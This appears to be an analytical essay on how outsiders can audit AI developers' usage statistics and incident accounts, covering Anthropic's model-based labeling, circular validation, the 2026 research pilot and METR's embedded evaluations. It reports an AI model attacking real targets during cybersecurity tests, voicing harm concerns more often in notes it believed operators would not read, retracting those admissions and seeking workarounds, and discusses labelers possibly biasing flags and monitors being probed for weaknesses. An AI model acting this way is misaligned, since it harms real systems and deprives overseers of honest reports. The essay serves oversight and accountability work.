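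Anthropic's study of Mythos 5 offers some evidence that a model's reports can depend on who will read them. Researchers paused the transcript of the break-in at different points and asked the model whether its actions might cause real harm. The model acknowledged that they might in 13% of ordinary answers and in 27% of answers that it was told were private notes the operators would not read. Anthropic says this suggests that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people.

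The model's answers were also inconsistent under further questioning. When it admitted some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was carrying on. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back what it was doing in only 7% of them.

These results don't establish deliberate deception. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, describes the effect of the private note as modest, and reports that answers to such questions were generally sensitive to small changes in wording. Unlike a labeler, the model had also spent hours on the task it was asked to justify.

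The known errors in labeling tools have more ordinary causes. A model gains nothing by mistaking a hotel stay for homelessness, or the word "you" for hostility. Anthropic attributes the misleading categories in its pilot to badly phrased questions. On this evidence, ordinary error is the better default explanation for a wrong label. Strategic misreporting in usage statistics is possible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

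A developer could also easily test whether a labeler's flags depend on how it expects them to be used. The developer would give the same labeler two random samples of 1,000 transcripts each, telling it that its flags on one sample will affect how the model is retrained and its flags on the other will be archived. If the labeler flagged about 10% of the archive sample, the test would usually detect a difference of four percentage points. A labeler that recognized the test could label both samples honestly, so finding no difference would be only partial evidence that the labeler is unbiased.

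### Where Claude checks Claude

In the 2024 system, Claude models summarized the conversations, named the clusters and then checked the names for private information. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that private details could survive several of these stages if the failures are correlated, and the attack by Annamalai and colleagues showed that the failures can be correlated.

Some of the validation is also circular. Clio's 94% accuracy figure comes from a test on artificial chats. A generated chat about leases probably sticks to leases more closely than Marta's did, and if the model that generates the chats is related to the one that classifies them, both may reflect the same assumptions about what such a conversation looks like. The test can show that the software sorts clear examples correctly, but not that Claude interprets unusual ones correctly.

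The circularity matters more where Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to evaluate Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave each conversation a concern score from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated this score as the ground truth for judging the classifiers because a separate check had found the scores reliable. Across clusters, the average score correlated at 0.71 with the share of conversations that the classifiers flagged.

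Disagreements between Claude and the classifiers showed the researchers that the classifiers were flagging harmless résumés. Agreement is harder to interpret, because nobody has a reason to recheck a cluster that both systems label harmless. Suppose 100 clusters contain harmful material and the classifiers miss 20 of them. If Claude also misses 20, but its errors are unrelated, it will catch about 16 of the ones the classifiers missed. If Claude misses the same 20, the classifiers will appear to have missed none.

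The process included some human review. Anthropic's staff checked some of Clio's real output by hand and reviewed suspicious accounts before removing them. In the 2026 pilot, they also read every cluster name and description before sharing them. But that review could only catch labels that looked wrong on their own. Someone who reads "Assistant explained a tenant's rights under a lease" cannot tell whether the explanation was correct.

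### Records that Claude does not write

A better check compares Claude's labels with information from another source. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) did this for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each transcript and assigned it to one of nine kinds of work. Anthropic then compared the labels with telemetry, the records the software keeps automatically, including whether a session added or deleted any lines of code. More than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or modifying code had added or deleted lines.

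Shared error can't explain that agreement, because Claude does not write the telemetry. The agreement is less impressive the more common code changes are. If 70% of all sessions changed code, labels assigned at random would be wrong 30% of the time, and the labeler would have eliminated at least two-thirds of those errors. The figure also leaves out code-writing sessions that the labeler put in another category.

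The check applies to the kind of work people did, not to whether the work was correct, since newly written code can still be wrong. To measure outcomes, Anthropic relied partly on a model's judgment of whether users had achieved their goals. It also used a stricter measure, verified success, which required at least one hard signal, such as passing tests, saved work that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user.

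Among users in software occupations, the model judged 89% of the sessions that produced code to be at least partly successful, while 34% were verified successes. The stricter measure excludes partial success, and many people close a session without running a test or saying thanks, so the gap does not measure the model's labeling error. But an auditor who quotes the 89% relies much more on a model's opinion than one who quotes the 34%.

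Verification can also introduce bias. People in management occupations had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software workers. Anthropic notes that this may be because managers are more likely to say when they got what they wanted.

The same error could affect more than one of the study's variables. Claude rated each user's expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or be corrected by it. If Claude wrongly corrected an experienced tenancy lawyer, the labeler might count that exchange as a sign that the lawyer was a novice. Claude's mistake would then appear in the statistics as the user's lack of expertise. The main finding, that sessions with more expert users succeed more often, also holds for verified success, so such errors probably don't explain all of it.

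Anthropic reports that its labels agreed with those of a strong reference model on most sessions. This agreement is weaker evidence than the telemetry because the two models could make the same mistakes. Human labels might not be more reliable, since Anthropic considers some of these sessions too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

METR has used known human times to check AI estimates of task length. In the pilot, Claude estimated how long a task would have taken without AI, and Anthropic reports that the estimates correlated with completion times from an earlier study of developers. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tested a language-model judge on 34 samples. The judge's estimates were on average within a factor of two to three of the human estimates, with a correlation of 0.83 on a logarithmic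 scale.

With only 34 samples, a correlation anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.91 would be plausible. Correlation also cannot detect consistent exaggeration. If the judge doubled every estimate, the correlation would still be 0.83, but the time that AI appeared to save would more than double. To catch this, researchers have to compare the average estimate with the average true time, which they can do using the human data.

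### The developer's first account

Even with better labels, Anthropic would still decide what to investigate, how to interpret the results and when to publish them. Evidence that its models misbehave could affect its sales, its regulation and the price of its shares. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company has filed an S-1, the document companies submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public.

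A developer's explanation of an incident can rest on the model's own account, as it did after the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. Anthropic based this on what Claude had written in its reasoning. It conducted the review with Irregular, the company that had supplied the misconfigured test environment, so both reviewers had a stake in the findings.

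According to a critic's list that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic also told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked the letter back.

In September, about six weeks after the first report, Anthropic published a much less favorable assessment that described the incidents as misalignment in the form of biased reasoning and recklessness. Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed", and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

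The change followed new evidence. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but went on attacking at about the same rate. It abandoned its original plan only when they inserted an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs. If the model had attacked because it sincerely believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have changed its behavior more.

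It is hard to say how much Anthropic's interests contributed to the first verdict. Haste is enough to explain it, and a company determined to protect its model would not have published the second. Anthropic also released the full Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can now dispute its interpretation. But for several weeks, anyone without the transcripts had to rely on an interpretation that favored the model. On September 2, US Representative Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested or fully answered most of his questions.

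METR's involvement improved the record before it had analyzed anything. While assembling material for METR, staff came across the transcripts of the fourth incident, which the July search had missed.

### What the pilot let outsiders do

Developers also usually choose the questions, a problem that the 2026 pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR addressed. Each group designed its own study, and Anthropic ran it on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic helped the researchers phrase questions so the tool could handle them and reviewed the proposals for legal and privacy risks, but says it did not steer them toward flattering results.

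Under the contracts, Anthropic could review the work only for user privacy, information that could help people break its usage rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The groups had about 60 days to analyze the results and share initial write-ups. Anthropic then asked the groups to correct some descriptions of the tool's methodology. The groups were free to publish their findings, including inconvenient ones.

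Stanford's group had real independence in choosing questions and drawing conclusions. It reported that over half of the conversations involved people delegating consequential work to Claude, often on legal or financial questions, which is more than earlier research had suggested. A regulator could use that finding to argue for closer supervision.

Anthropic kept more control over the evidence. It chose partners it already knew and trusted to cope with an early version of the program, and it paid for the runs. Outside researchers saw no conversations. Anthropic staff redacted or removed 1.9% of the open-ended clusters for Stanford, 3.33% for Oxford and 1.8% for METR before handing over the results. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, which ran the program, had the final say on what to share.

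These percentages are small, but an auditor would need to know which clusters were altered or removed. In METR's case, those clusters held 2.96% of the conversations, so they could include every instance of a behavior that occurred in 1 in 100. Anthropic says it told the researchers which clusters it had altered or removed and why, which makes quiet censorship difficult. When clusters described misuse, it redacted only those that revealed how users had got around its safeguards, and shared those that showed only what people had tried to do.

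Anthropic has a good reason not to publish clusters that contain instructions for defeating its safeguards, but an auditor could use those clusters to find where the safeguards fail. A trusted outsider could read them in confidence and report whether the redactions were fair. METR has done this for a different kind of document, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk. It judged that, on balance, publicly stated reasons justified the redactions, and that the public version accurately indicated them.

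Freedom to publish also doesn't let outside researchers correct a labeling error they can't detect. Suppose 2,500 of the 250,000 conversations in a study contained a fault, and Claude recognized 20% of those. The researchers would receive a count of 500. They could publish and criticize that count, but their contract wouldn't help them find the other 2,000. Their trial runs on WildChat wouldn't help either, because its conversations differ from Claude's. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when no one can read the conversations.

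The pilot also required a lot of staff time, which Anthropic names as an obstacle to expanding it. Publishing the data helps because anyone can now reanalyze the clusters, but they will still be working from Claude's descriptions.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the developer and can examine systems that the public cannot see. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

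METR had already tried something similar. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how one of its researchers worked inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors the company's AI agents. According to METR, the three-week exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, also found new weaknesses. These evaluators could attack the monitoring system themselves, whereas the pilot's researchers could only study the tool's output.

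Access of this kind would make shared error much easier to detect. Suppose an embedded evaluator had 20 conversations in which people had confirmed a fault. A judge with 90% recall would catch about 18 of them, and one with 20% recall would catch about four. The weaker judge would have less than a 0.3% chance of catching ten or more. If faults occur in 1% of conversations, the evaluator would need to read about 2,000, with the users' permission, to find those 20. A small team could do this in a few weeks and learn whether the reported rate is nearly right or far too low.

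A developer can also give outside reviewers evidence that it doesn't publish. For its *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*, METR used a version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report with five passages that the public version omits, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where nonpublic evidence had informed its conclusions. Readers can't check that evidence, but they know that someone outside the company has seen it.

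The inquiry into the break-ins should go further. Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, and to let those employees share confidential information. Before the agreement, according to The Decoder, METR had argued that outside investigators should also be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data. Anthropic calls the access "wide-ranging", but the examples it gives are transcripts and employees.

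| Arrangement | What outsiders could examine | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 usage-data pilot | Cluster descriptions and tallies, after Anthropic's redactions | Data published in August, when Oxford and METR were still completing their write-ups |
| METR's reviews of risk reports | Redacted passages, internal documents and answers to questions | Reviews of two sections of the August report published on October 20 and November 5 |
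| METR staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Internal monitoring systems, for three weeks at each company | Results published in March and October |
| METR's inquiry into the break-ins | Transcripts and employees | No findings on METR's list of updates, which runs to November 5 |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the announcement of the inquiry to September 9. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, so if the period began that day, it ended on November 4. It would not be surprising if there were no report the next day, and Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR considered necessary. But both sides must agree to an extension, so the company under investigation has a say in how long the investigation lasts.

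Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. METR needs developers' cooperation for much of its work, and a harsh report could make it harder to get access again. The companies that participated in METR's cross-industry risk report could also approve which nonpublic evidence it disclosed, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR's record offers some reassurance. It has published weaknesses in two companies' monitoring, and according to thezvi, it questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk report in one review while agreeing that the risk was low.

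A developer could weaken these incentives by agreeing on terms with the evaluator before anyone knows the results. The contract could fix the evaluator's funding and access for a set period, let the evaluator choose which transcripts to sample, and allow it to state publicly when the developer refuses a request. The developer could still protect its security and its users' privacy, but readers would know when it had withheld evidence.
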